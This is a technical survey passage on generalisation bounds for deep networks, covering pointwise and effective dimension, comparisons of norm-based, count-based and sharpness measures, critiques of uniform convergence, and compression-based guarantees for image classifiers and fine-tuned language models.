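Two networks whose weight matrices have the same ranks can learn very different features (the outputs of their hidden layers). The features may occupy only a few directions even when every weight matrix has full rank. Li and Xu use this to give each trained network its own complexity. Their bound holds for all networks in the class at once, but its value depends on the network. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, which bounds the largest generalisation gap over the set of weights that training visits on a given dataset.

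### Prior mass near the trained function

Let π be a prior distribution over functions, chosen before seeing the data. For a trained function f, let $\pi_\varepsilon(f)$ be the prior probability of drawing a function within distance ε of f. The pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is $\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon(f))$. It is small when the prior assigns high probability to functions that behave almost like f.

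A short PAC-Bayes argument turns this into a guarantee. Draw a random function from the prior restricted to those within ε of f. The KL divergence of this distribution from the full prior is exactly $\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon(f))$. If the distance between two functions is the difference between their generalisation gaps, then going from the random function back to f changes the gap by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f therefore satisfies

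$$\text{gap}(f)\;\le\;\frac54\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon(f))+\ln(K/\delta)}{2m}}\right\},$$

where K is 11 at m = 50,000. If a fraction $e^{-153}$ of the prior lies within 0.04 of the trained network, for example, the gap is at most 0.10 with probability 99 per cent.

The earlier PAC-Bayes proofs added Gaussian noise to the weights. Here the random functions can have any distribution, and only their losses matter, so rescaling a network's units changes nothing. (The network bound below loses this property, because it depends on the Frobenius norm of the weights.)

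The logarithm of the covering number equals the largest pointwise dimension in the class, up to a constant factor in the radius, if one picks the prior that makes this largest value as small as possible. Li and Xu also prove a chaining version, which integrates $\sqrt{\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon(f))}$ over all scales for f alone, whereas Dudley's integral uses the worst function at every scale. If the pointwise dimension grows like $c/\varepsilon^2$, a single scale gives a bound of order $(c/m)^{1/4}$, and the integral improves this to $\sqrt{c/m}$, up to logarithmic factors.

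The largest absolute gap in the class is at least half the largest value of the single-scale bound's complexity term, so in this sense the bound is tight. This follows almost directly from the choice of distance, because no two gaps can differ by more than twice the largest absolute gap, and a ball of that radius therefore contains the whole class. But the distance depends on the unknown gaps, so nobody can compute it. For networks, Li and Xu replace it with the root-mean-square difference in loss, and give examples where the chaining bound with this distance is far from tight. No matching lower bound can hold for every individual function, since a function can have a gap of zero and a positive complexity term.

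In geometry, pointwise dimension usually means the limit of $\ln\pi_\varepsilon(f)/\ln\varepsilon$ as ε goes to zero, a definition that *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) traces to a 1982 paper by Young. Li and Xu keep ε finite to avoid counting directions that matter only at a much finer scale.

### Following a change through the learned features

To estimate $\pi_\varepsilon(f)$, Li and Xu work out which changes to the weights leave the outputs nearly the same. Sampling from the prior wouldn't work, because with a dimension of 153 it would take about $e^{153}$ draws to land in the ball once.

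They start from an exact identity. If two matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ change by $D_1$ and $D_2$, their product $W_2W_1$ changes by

$$(W_2+D_2)\,D_1\;+\;D_2\,W_1.$$

If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are single numbers, raising $W_1$ from 2 to 2.5 and $W_2$ from 3 to 4 changes their product from 6 to 10. The two terms are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2, which add up to the full change of 4. A first-order Taylor expansion gives only 3.5, because it omits the product of the two changes.

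For a deep network whose matrices change from $W_i$ to $W_i'$, let $v_i(x)$ again be the trained network's input to layer i, and let $T_i'$ be everything in the changed network above the matrix $W_i'$. Then

$$f_{W'}(x)-f_W(x)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[T_i'\big(W_i'\,v_i(x)\big)-T_i'\big(W_i\,v_i(x)\big)\Big].$$

Neighbouring terms cancel, which leaves only the two networks' outputs. Within each term, the layers below i have their trained weights, the layers above have their new ones, and only layer i differs. Let $M_i$ be the most that the layers above can amplify a difference at layer i, and let $V_i$ be the matrix whose columns are $v_i(x_1),\dots,v_i(x_m)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean squared change in the output over the sample is at most

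$$\frac{L}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{L}M_i^2\,\big\|(W_i'-W_i)\,V_i\big\|_F^2.$$

The covering proof of Bartlett and colleagues bounded the inputs to layer i by a product of spectral norms. Here the formula keeps the actual features $V_i$. If these features have no component in some direction, changing the weights in that direction by any amount does not change the layer's output on the sample.

### Counting the directions in the features

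The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of $V_iV_i^\top$ measure how strongly the features occupy each direction. For weights of norm at most R and a tolerance of ε, the effective rank $r_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of eigenvalues with $\lambda_kR^2\ge m\varepsilon^2/2$. The effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}}\;=\;\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{r_{\text{eff}}}\ln\frac{8R^2\lambda_k}{m\varepsilon^2}.$$

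Every direction that counts adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, and stronger ones add more. Take R = 1 and four eigenvalues which, divided by m, are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001:

| Tolerance ε | Effective rank | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 15.7 |

In the network bound, the factor $LM_i^2$ multiplies the eigenvalues. If the layers above amplify ten times as much, every eigenvalue grows a hundredfold, which has the same effect as dividing ε by ten. At ε = 0.1, this raises the effective dimension from 6.6 to 15.7, so its square root grows by a factor of only 1.5, whereas a norm-based bound would grow tenfold.

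Li and Xu state their result informally as

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{L}(h_i+h_{i-1})\,d_{\text{eff}}\big(V_iV_i^\top\big)},$$

where layer i has $h_{i-1}$ inputs and $h_i$ outputs. The informal version leaves out the amplification factors, on the grounds that they enter only through logarithms. That is true when the features have low rank or their eigenvalues fall exponentially. If the eigenvalues fall only like $1/k^2$, ten times as much amplification gives about ten times as many directions above the threshold, until the count reaches the width.

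For the example network whose features fill all 100 dimensions of every layer, the informal bound without logarithms is 1.9, slightly worse than the 1.3 from counting weights. If every layer after the first received features spanning only 10 dimensions, the bound would be 0.86. Setting r = 10 doesn't guarantee this, because a ReLU can spread vectors from a 10-dimensional subspace over all 100 dimensions. The bound therefore uses a different kind of structure from the low-rank bounds of Ledent and colleagues.

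### Choosing a prior without knowing the features

The prior must not depend on the data, but the directions that the trained features occupy depend on the trained weights. If we knew those directions in advance, we could spread the prior evenly over weights that act only on them. The volume of an ellipsoid would then give the effective dimension.

Li and Xu build the prior in stages. For each layer, they draw a rank r, then a random r-dimensional subspace of the layer's input space, then weights that act only on that subspace. The prior mass near the trained network is at least the probability of drawing a suitable subspace times the probability of then drawing suitable weights, so its negative logarithm is at most the sum of the negative logarithms of these two probabilities. The subspace doesn't have to match exactly. An error in a given direction matters only in proportion to the strength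 of the features in that direction, and a new covering result for the set of all subspaces takes this into account.

The weights and the subspace containing the features take a similar number of parameters to describe. In a layer with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and features in 10 directions, each output needs 10 weights, or 1,000 in total. Describing a 10-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space takes another 10 × 90 = 900 numbers. The factor $h_i+h_{i-1}$ in the bound comes from adding these two counts, and their sum of 1,900 is still far fewer than the layer's 10,000 weights.

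This depends on the layered structure, because all the outputs of a layer share the same input features and can therefore share one subspace. A general nonlinear model with 90,100 parameters would need a subspace of the whole parameter space, and describing each direction in it would take about 90,000 numbers.

### Features on new data

A network can agree with the trained one on every training example and still differ from it on new data, so the distance between functions has to include both. The theorem that Li and Xu prove without further conditions on the features' spectra therefore replaces $V_iV_i^\top$ with

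$$V_iV_i^\top+m\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x)\,v_i(x)^\top\big],$$

where the expectation is over new inputs. It assumes a bounded Lipschitz loss, features with finite second moments, and amplification limits $M_i$ that hold on new data too. The theorem shows that compressed features are enough for a small gap, provided they are also compressed on new data. But one can't compute the bound from the training sample.

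A second theorem uses only the training features but requires an extra two-part condition. In directions where the training features are strong, the features on new data can be stronger by at most a constant factor. In all other directions, they must stay below a constant times the threshold for counting a direction.

The condition has to hold for every network in the class, every layer and every scale, so it is itself a form of uniform convergence. A single network could violate it by having a hidden unit that is inactive on all training examples but often strongly active on new ones, even if training would never find that network. Li and Xu leave the condition as an open problem. They suggest deriving it from assumptions about the tails of the feature distribution, and pose the two-layer case as a first step. They also mention splitting the sample. Held-out examples would help estimate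 the features on new data, but they would also give a direct estimate of the test error.

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the error of a fixed trained model through its learned representations. The bound depends on the representations' intrinsic dimension, which determines how quickly their distribution on a sample approaches their distribution on the whole population as the sample grows.

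### An exponential improvement over a norm bound

Li and Xu replace each logarithm $\ln(1+x)$ in their theorem with the larger quantity $x$ to get a bound with the usual product of spectral norms. They then construct a case in which their original bound is exponentially smaller than this spectral bound. The network is a single weight equal to 1, every input is the number $e^t$, and the sample size is about $e^{4t}$. The original bound is of order $\sqrt t\,e^{-2t}$, and the spectral bound is of order $e^{-t}$. At $t = 3$, the inputs are about 20, there are about 163,000 examples, and the two bounds are about 0.004 and 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

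Li and Xu point out that the example compares two bounds without measuring the actual gaps. If the label is constant too, all examples are identical and the gap is zero. For inputs of size $B=e^t$, the comparison is between $\sqrt{\ln B/m}$ and $B/\sqrt m$. A parameter-counting bound with a logarithmic dependence on scale would give the same improvement with one weight, so the example doesn't show that compressed features help.

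### Measurements on trained networks

Li and Xu define the Riemannian Dimension as the sum of $(h_i+h_{i-1})\,d_{\text{eff}}$ over the layers, plus small logarithmic terms. They computed it for networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven shared a width that ranged from 64 to 4,096 across the networks. The table also shows the square root of the ratio of the dimension to the number of training images (60,000), and the same calculation for the number of weights.

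| Width | Weights | Riemannian Dimension | Bound from weights | Bound from dimension | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 10 | 33 | 2.1% |
| 512 | 8.4 million | 53 million | 12 | 30 | 1.9% |
| 2,048 | 35 million | 50 million | 24 | 29 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 44 | 28 | 2.1% |

The dimension falls by a quarter while the number of weights grows nineteenfold. But every value is vacuous by a wide margin, even without ε and the outer constant. The dimension is smaller than the number of weights only at the largest width. The gap doesn't follow the dimension, since it is about the same at widths 64 and 4,096.

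The upper layers compress their features strongly. At width 4,096, the features entering the last six layers have effective ranks between 12 and 22, but these layers contribute little to the total. The second weight matrix, which connects the two fixed layers, has input features with the full effective rank of 2,048. This matrix alone adds at least 5.8 million to the dimension, enough for a bound of 9.8. Multiplying the effective ranks by the layer sizes gives about 15 million for the narrowest network and 18 million for the widest. The fall in the dimension must therefore come from the logarithms, which depend on the strength of the features relative to ε, not from fewer directions.

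These values are not certified guarantees, because they assume the unproved condition on new data and replace each $M_i$ with the product of the spectral norms of the layers above layer $i$. That product is a valid bound only if it also holds for the nearby networks in the proof. Sharper local estimates of amplification could lower the values.

For ResNets with 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, the reported dimension rises from 8.8 million at 20 layers to 10.0 million at 32, then falls to 2.6 million at 110. The gap falls from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points over the same range, so the two mostly move together. The bounds lie between 7 and 14, so they are again vacuous. The dimension exceeds the number of weights in all six networks.

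The ResNet figures are also harder to interpret. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed each layer's features with a random projection to one eighth of their dimension. In the 20-layer and 32-layer networks, the effective rank of all five layers they list is exactly one eighth of the layer's size, the largest value the projection allows, so the true ranks may be higher. In the 110-layer network, four of the five listed ranks are 0, including the rank of the input images. The calculation treats the ResNet as a plain fully connected network, so its product of spectral norms may badly misjudge how much a network with skip connections and normalisation layers amplifies a change. The totals don't fit the theorem's formula for a fully connected network either. A layer with 16,384 inputs and an effective rank of 2,048 should contribute at least 23 million, but the reported total for the whole 20-layer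 network is 8.8 million.

After a brief initial phase of training, the effective ranks fell sharply and the Riemannian Dimension fell by orders of magnitude. Li and Xu conclude that stochastic gradient descent with momentum implicitly favours networks of low dimension. But they tested no other optimiser, and all their runs used weight decay, which directly shrinks the weight norms in the formula. They also propose adding the complexity to the training loss as a penalty, and show that the resulting network's expected loss would exceed that of any chosen benchmark network by at most a term based on the benchmark's own complexity. Their experiments include neither this penalty nor networks trained on random labels, which would test whether the dimension separates learning from memorisation.

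## What the bounds say about real trained networks

Li and Xu's complexity bound, like nearly every other bound so far, gave values far above 1 on real networks. Most of these values come from papers that tested their own bound on their own networks, so they are hard to compare.

### Twelve bounds on the same networks

*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) compares twelve upper bounds on Rademacher complexity, using the measured weight norms of two convolutional ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks had 6 and 11 layers, and their test accuracies were 72.5 and 77.9 per cent. All twelve bounds exceeded 1 for both networks. The peeling bounds grew much faster with depth than the covering bounds, because the products of matrix norms grew faster than the products of Lipschitz constants.

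The smallest values came from bounds that depend mainly on the number of weights. Graf and colleagues derived one of these, which is $12\sqrt{2W/m}$ for W weights, times a factor that depends on the norms only through a logarithm. The 6-layer network has about 2.4 million weights and the 11-layer network about 5.3 million. With m = 50,000 training images, the bound is at least 97 for the 6-layer network and 146 for the 11-layer network, however small the norms are.

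They also derived a norm-based covering bound that measures the shared filter weights of a convolutional layer instead of its full matrix. They evaluated both new bounds on a ResNet18 without normalisation layers, trained on three image datasets of increasing difficulty. Then they trained it again with limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant and distance from initialisation, tightening the limits as far as they could without raising the test error.

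| Dataset and training | Norm-based bound | Count-based bound | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no limits | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, no limits | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet, no limits | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, with limits | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, with limits | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
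| Tiny ImageNet, with limits | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The norm-based bound ranks the three tasks correctly and falls sharply when the gap between training and test error shrinks, while the count-based bound barely moves. Graf and colleagues therefore prefer the norm-based bound as a measure of capacity, although it is much larger. But without limits on the networks, it grows 4,500-fold from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, while the gap grows only 2.6-fold. The limits hardly changed the test error, so they reduced the gap mainly by stopping the networks from fitting their training data.

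### A bound of 12 per cent

Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, claims that peeling can already give a useful bound for a deep network. The paper reports an error bound of 12.1 per cent, which holds with probability 95 per cent, for a convolutional network trained on 12,665 MNIST images to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1. The network's test error was 0.095 per cent, or about 2 mistakes in 2,115 images. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the bound is a real guarantee if the proof is right.

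The theorem starts from $\sqrt{(n+1)/m}$ for n input pixels, which is 0.25 here, and multiplies it by one factor for each layer. That factor is the layer's weight norm, meaning the largest sum of absolute weights entering a unit, times the Lipschitz constant of the activation. The network uses the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so the activations in its three layers contribute a factor of 1/64. The reported complexity of 0.00504 then implies that the product of the three weight norms is about 1.3. If ReLUs replaced the sigmoids and the weights stayed the same, the complexity would be 64 times as large and the bound would exceed 5.

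The sigmoid is also convenient because subtracting its value at zero makes it an odd function. Odd activations avoid the factor of 2 per layer, as Neyshabur and colleagues noted in 2015. Truong claims that ReLUs don't need this factor either, and describes the result as independent of depth. The claim about ReLUs is doubtful, because a small example by Neyshabur and colleagues shows that a ReLU can raise the complexity by a factor of 13/12. In any case, the bound still contains the product of the layer norms.

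The theorem also contains a smaller error. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, which should add $1/(2\sqrt m)$ to the complexity at each layer, but the theorem puts this term inside the product, where it becomes almost zero. Adding it back for the last layer alone raises the error bound from 12 to about 19 per cent.

The result doesn't extend safely to more than two classes. The complexity term is proportional to the number of classes, and the proof assumes that the competing classes' scores are in the same order for every input. This assumption is harmless with two classes, because there is only one competitor, but unrealistic with ten. Lei and Xie also got their bounds below 1 on easy two-class tasks, for networks with one hidden layer.

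### Do the bounds rank networks correctly?

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it were larger for networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, using 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They chose three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, and trained one network for every combination. They trained all the networks to about the same training loss, because differences in that loss would help predict the generalisation gap.

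"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" evaluates more than 40 measures by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly by generalization gap minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A high τ can be misleading. Depth had a strong effect on the gap, so a measure based only on depth would reach 0.36. The paper therefore also computes τ among networks that differ in only one setting and averages the results over the seven settings, which lowers the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

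| Measure | τ, all pairs | τ, only depth varies | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus a little noise | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

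The spectral bound, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, got 77 per cent of the pairs wrong. Deeper networks in this collection generalised better, but the bound was larger for them. More dropout also reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms. The path norm did much better, though its values for real networks are extremely large. The best measure in the table was sharpness, which comes from PAC-Bayes theory and is high when a small change to the weights, relative to their size, spoils the fit to the training data.

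Because averages can hide consistent failures, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) looks at the worst case. It compares 24 measures on pairs of networks that differ in one setting, using CIFAR-10 and a dataset of photographed house numbers, and excludes pairs whose generalization gaps differ by less than the experimental noise. Each measure had at least one change of settings for which it predicted the wrong direction in every run.

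This standard is harsh, since a measure fails if it does badly in one case among hundreds. The detailed results are more favourable. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, and norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. The effect of depth was hard to predict with any of the measures. The effect of width was also hard to predict, but width hardly changed the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

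Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that even the path norm, which did relatively well in the earlier studies, depends heavily on details of training. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With the smallest training sets, the path norm was about 10⁵ under stochastic gradient descent with momentum and about 0.1 under the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back above 10⁵. The test error barely changed. The path norm also kept drifting after the network had fitted all its training data, downwards with one optimiser and upwards with the other.

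Part of the reason is that normalisation layers make a network's output independent of the scale of many of its weights. Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable schedule of rising learning rates can enlarge those weights without changing the function the network computes at any step. A measure based on their size then grows without limit while the error stays the same.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Another PAC-Bayes bound put the three datasets in the right order and stayed close to the actual errors on two-class versions of them. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set, which is higher for simpler data. But the calculation approximates the network with a Gaussian process, a model of infinitely wide networks that do not learn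 features. The bound also applies to a random function that fits the data, not to the trained network, and it can't reflect the choice of optimiser.

In 2024, Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Thomas Weinberger proved that no bound computed from only the training set and the learned function can be tight on every data distribution. Suppose a flexible network fits every training label. Its predictions might also be right everywhere else, so that its error is 0, or the correct labels away from the sample might be coin flips, so that its error is one half. The bound has the same value in both cases because the sample and the network are the same. To be valid in the second case it must be at least one half, which is far too large in the first. Knowing the training algorithm helps only partly, because an algorithm that learns well on some distributions can't have a bound that is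 tight on all of them. The theorem does not rule out bounds that are tight on natural images and rely on some assumption about them.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The networks fitted the whole training set without any change to the training settings, but their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The networks could also fit random labels when the images were pure noise.

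Random binary labels are the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity. If training can fit almost any of them, the class of classifiers it can reach has complexity close to 1, which makes the bound trivial. Uniform convergence over all the networks that an architecture and a training method can produce therefore cannot explain generalisation, because that class includes networks that memorised random labels.

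A smaller class, restricted to networks with norms as small as those learned from real labels, might still have low complexity. Bartlett and colleagues compared normalised margins for real and random labels and found that memorising usually takes larger weights relative to the margins.

### Uniform convergence over the networks that training selects

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks on growing subsets of MNIST and evaluated the covering and PAC-Bayes bounds based on spectral norms. The test error fell as the training set grew, but the bounds rose. A bound of the form $C/\sqrt m$ shrinks only if $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt m$, and the weights moved so far from their initial values that $C$ grew faster. Dziugaite and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a bound based on Frobenius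 norms, though mainly in small, shallow networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a case that better norms can't fix, because no choice of class works. In a version with convenient numbers, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a signal coordinate equal to $y/\sqrt{8m}$, and 1,024m noise coordinates. The noise coordinates form a random vector ξ of length about 1 that is independent of the label. One step of gradient descent on a linear classifier, starting from zero, gives weights proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$.

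On a new example, the signal contributes y/8 to the score and the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 1/32. The classifier makes a mistake only if the noise is at least four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.003 per cent of the time. On a training example, that example's own noise vector is part of the weights, so the noise contributes an extra y. The score is therefore about 1.125y, and the classifier fits the training set perfectly.

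If we reverse the noise vector of every training example but keep its signal and label, the example's own noise contributes −y, so the score is about −0.875y. The classifier then gets every altered example wrong. Yet the altered sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

This makes uniform convergence bounds nearly vacuous, even when they cover only the classifiers that training produces from typical samples. Any set of typical samples with a total probability above one half must contain some sample together with its altered version. The classifier trained on the original has an error rate of 100 per cent on the altered sample and almost 0 on new data. A bound that holds for all these classifiers on all samples in the set must therefore allow a difference of nearly 1 between training and test error.

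The difference is harmless here because the error on the sample is higher than the error on new data. The argument would not apply to a guarantee that limited only how far test error exceeds training error. It does apply to Rademacher bounds, because symmetrisation gives the same limit, $2R_m$, in both directions. Any class that contains these classifiers therefore has $2R_m$ close to 1, and its Rademacher bound is vacuous even though every classifier that training selects performs very well on new data.

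The proof concerns a linear classifier on artificial data. Nagarajan and Kolter added an experiment with a ReLU network that had one hidden layer of 100,000 units and learned to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified almost all of the moved points, though it did well on new ones. Neither the theorem nor the experiment establishes whether image classifiers make similar errors near their training data.

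Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that one can apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. Let f be the trained predictor and g a surrogate, a simpler predictor that behaves similarly. Then

$$\text{gap}(f) = \big[\text{test}(f)-\text{test}(g)\big] + \text{gap}(g) + \big[\text{train}(g)-\text{train}(f)\big],$$

where "test" is the expected loss on new data and "train" the average loss on the sample. Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term, and g may fit the training data less well than f.

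In the example above, let g be the trained classifier with all its noise weights set to zero. It is the same function for every sample and makes no mistakes, so its gap is zero. The first bracket is 0.003 per cent and the last is zero, and together they fully account for the trained classifier's performance. Negrea and colleagues obtain surrogates more generally by averaging out part of the randomness in the training sample or by removing noise from its labels. They also apply the method to linear regression that fits noisy data exactly. Surrogates are hard to find, however. In the example, one has to know which coordinates are noise, and nobody knows the equivalent for a large image classifier.

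### Guarantees from compression

Methods that do give useful guarantees for large networks usually show that a trained network has a short description. Suppose a code fixed before training describes a model in C bits. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model with a failure probability of about $\delta\,2^{-C}$ keeps the total failure probability below δ, because the weights $2^{-C}$ add up to at most 1. For accuracies and other quantities between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most

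$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This is the bound for finite classes from the first section, but with a separate complexity term for each model, set by the length of the model's description. It holds however the model was found. With 456,285 examples, a description of 8,000 bits gives a gap of at most 0.08. Writing out four billion weights at 16 bits each gives a bound of 220.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks by using random weights. They trained the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the weights to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. For distinguishing the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, they obtained error bounds of about 16 to 22 per cent for networks whose test error was about 3 per cent. The bounds apply to a network that draws new random weights for each prediction.

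In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply compression to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. The training method rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The original model is public and fixed, so only the change to its weights needs a description. They first train a "teacher" without limiting its size. Then they train a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student can change the original model only through a small number of adjustable values. Finally, they round each value to one of five levels.

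Generated text is random, which complicates the proof. Zhu and colleagues treat the randomness as noise drawn in advance, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. Sampling 64 answers for each prompt makes the error from this randomness negligible.

The experiments covered four kinds of task: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The training sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts. On every task, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy but above the original model's. For three of the tasks, the penalty for the description's length was 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to at most about a kilobyte. Imitation and rounding lowered accuracy by another 6 to 11 points compared with the teacher. Without the teacher, the bounds were about 15 per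 cent lower on average, and a standard method of fine-tuning the same model gave only vacuous bounds.

The guarantee holds with 95 per cent probability and covers the student's average accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. It doesn't cover the more accurate teacher or different kinds of question. It also requires the original model to be independent of the training prompts. Several of the datasets are public, so this condition would fail if the model had seen some of them in earlier training.

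The guarantees are weaker for language models before fine-tuning. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bounds on the number of internal features a model uses instead of the number of weights. The loss measures, in bits, how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). GPT-2 Small has a measured loss of 7.37 bits and a bound of 14.84, while guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens gives 15.62. A loss of 14.84 bits equals the loss from guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens. The bound for the larger Gemma-2B is better, at 13.60 bits compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds use a calibration sample of 200,000. With a sample of 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

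A small bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis examined compression bounds that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022 for image classifiers. The compressed networks made many errors on their own training data, and these errors accounted for most of the bound. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. The bounds were therefore tight mainly because the compressed network's training error was close to its test error. They give little insight into the original network, which fits its training data almost perfectly.

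If the aim is only to certify a model, held-out data work better than these bounds. With 10,000 new prompts, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 95 per cent that the true accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one. This guarantee applies to both the teacher and the student and needs no compression. But as Dziugaite and colleagues point out, such a test estimates the error precisely while giving almost no information about its causes.
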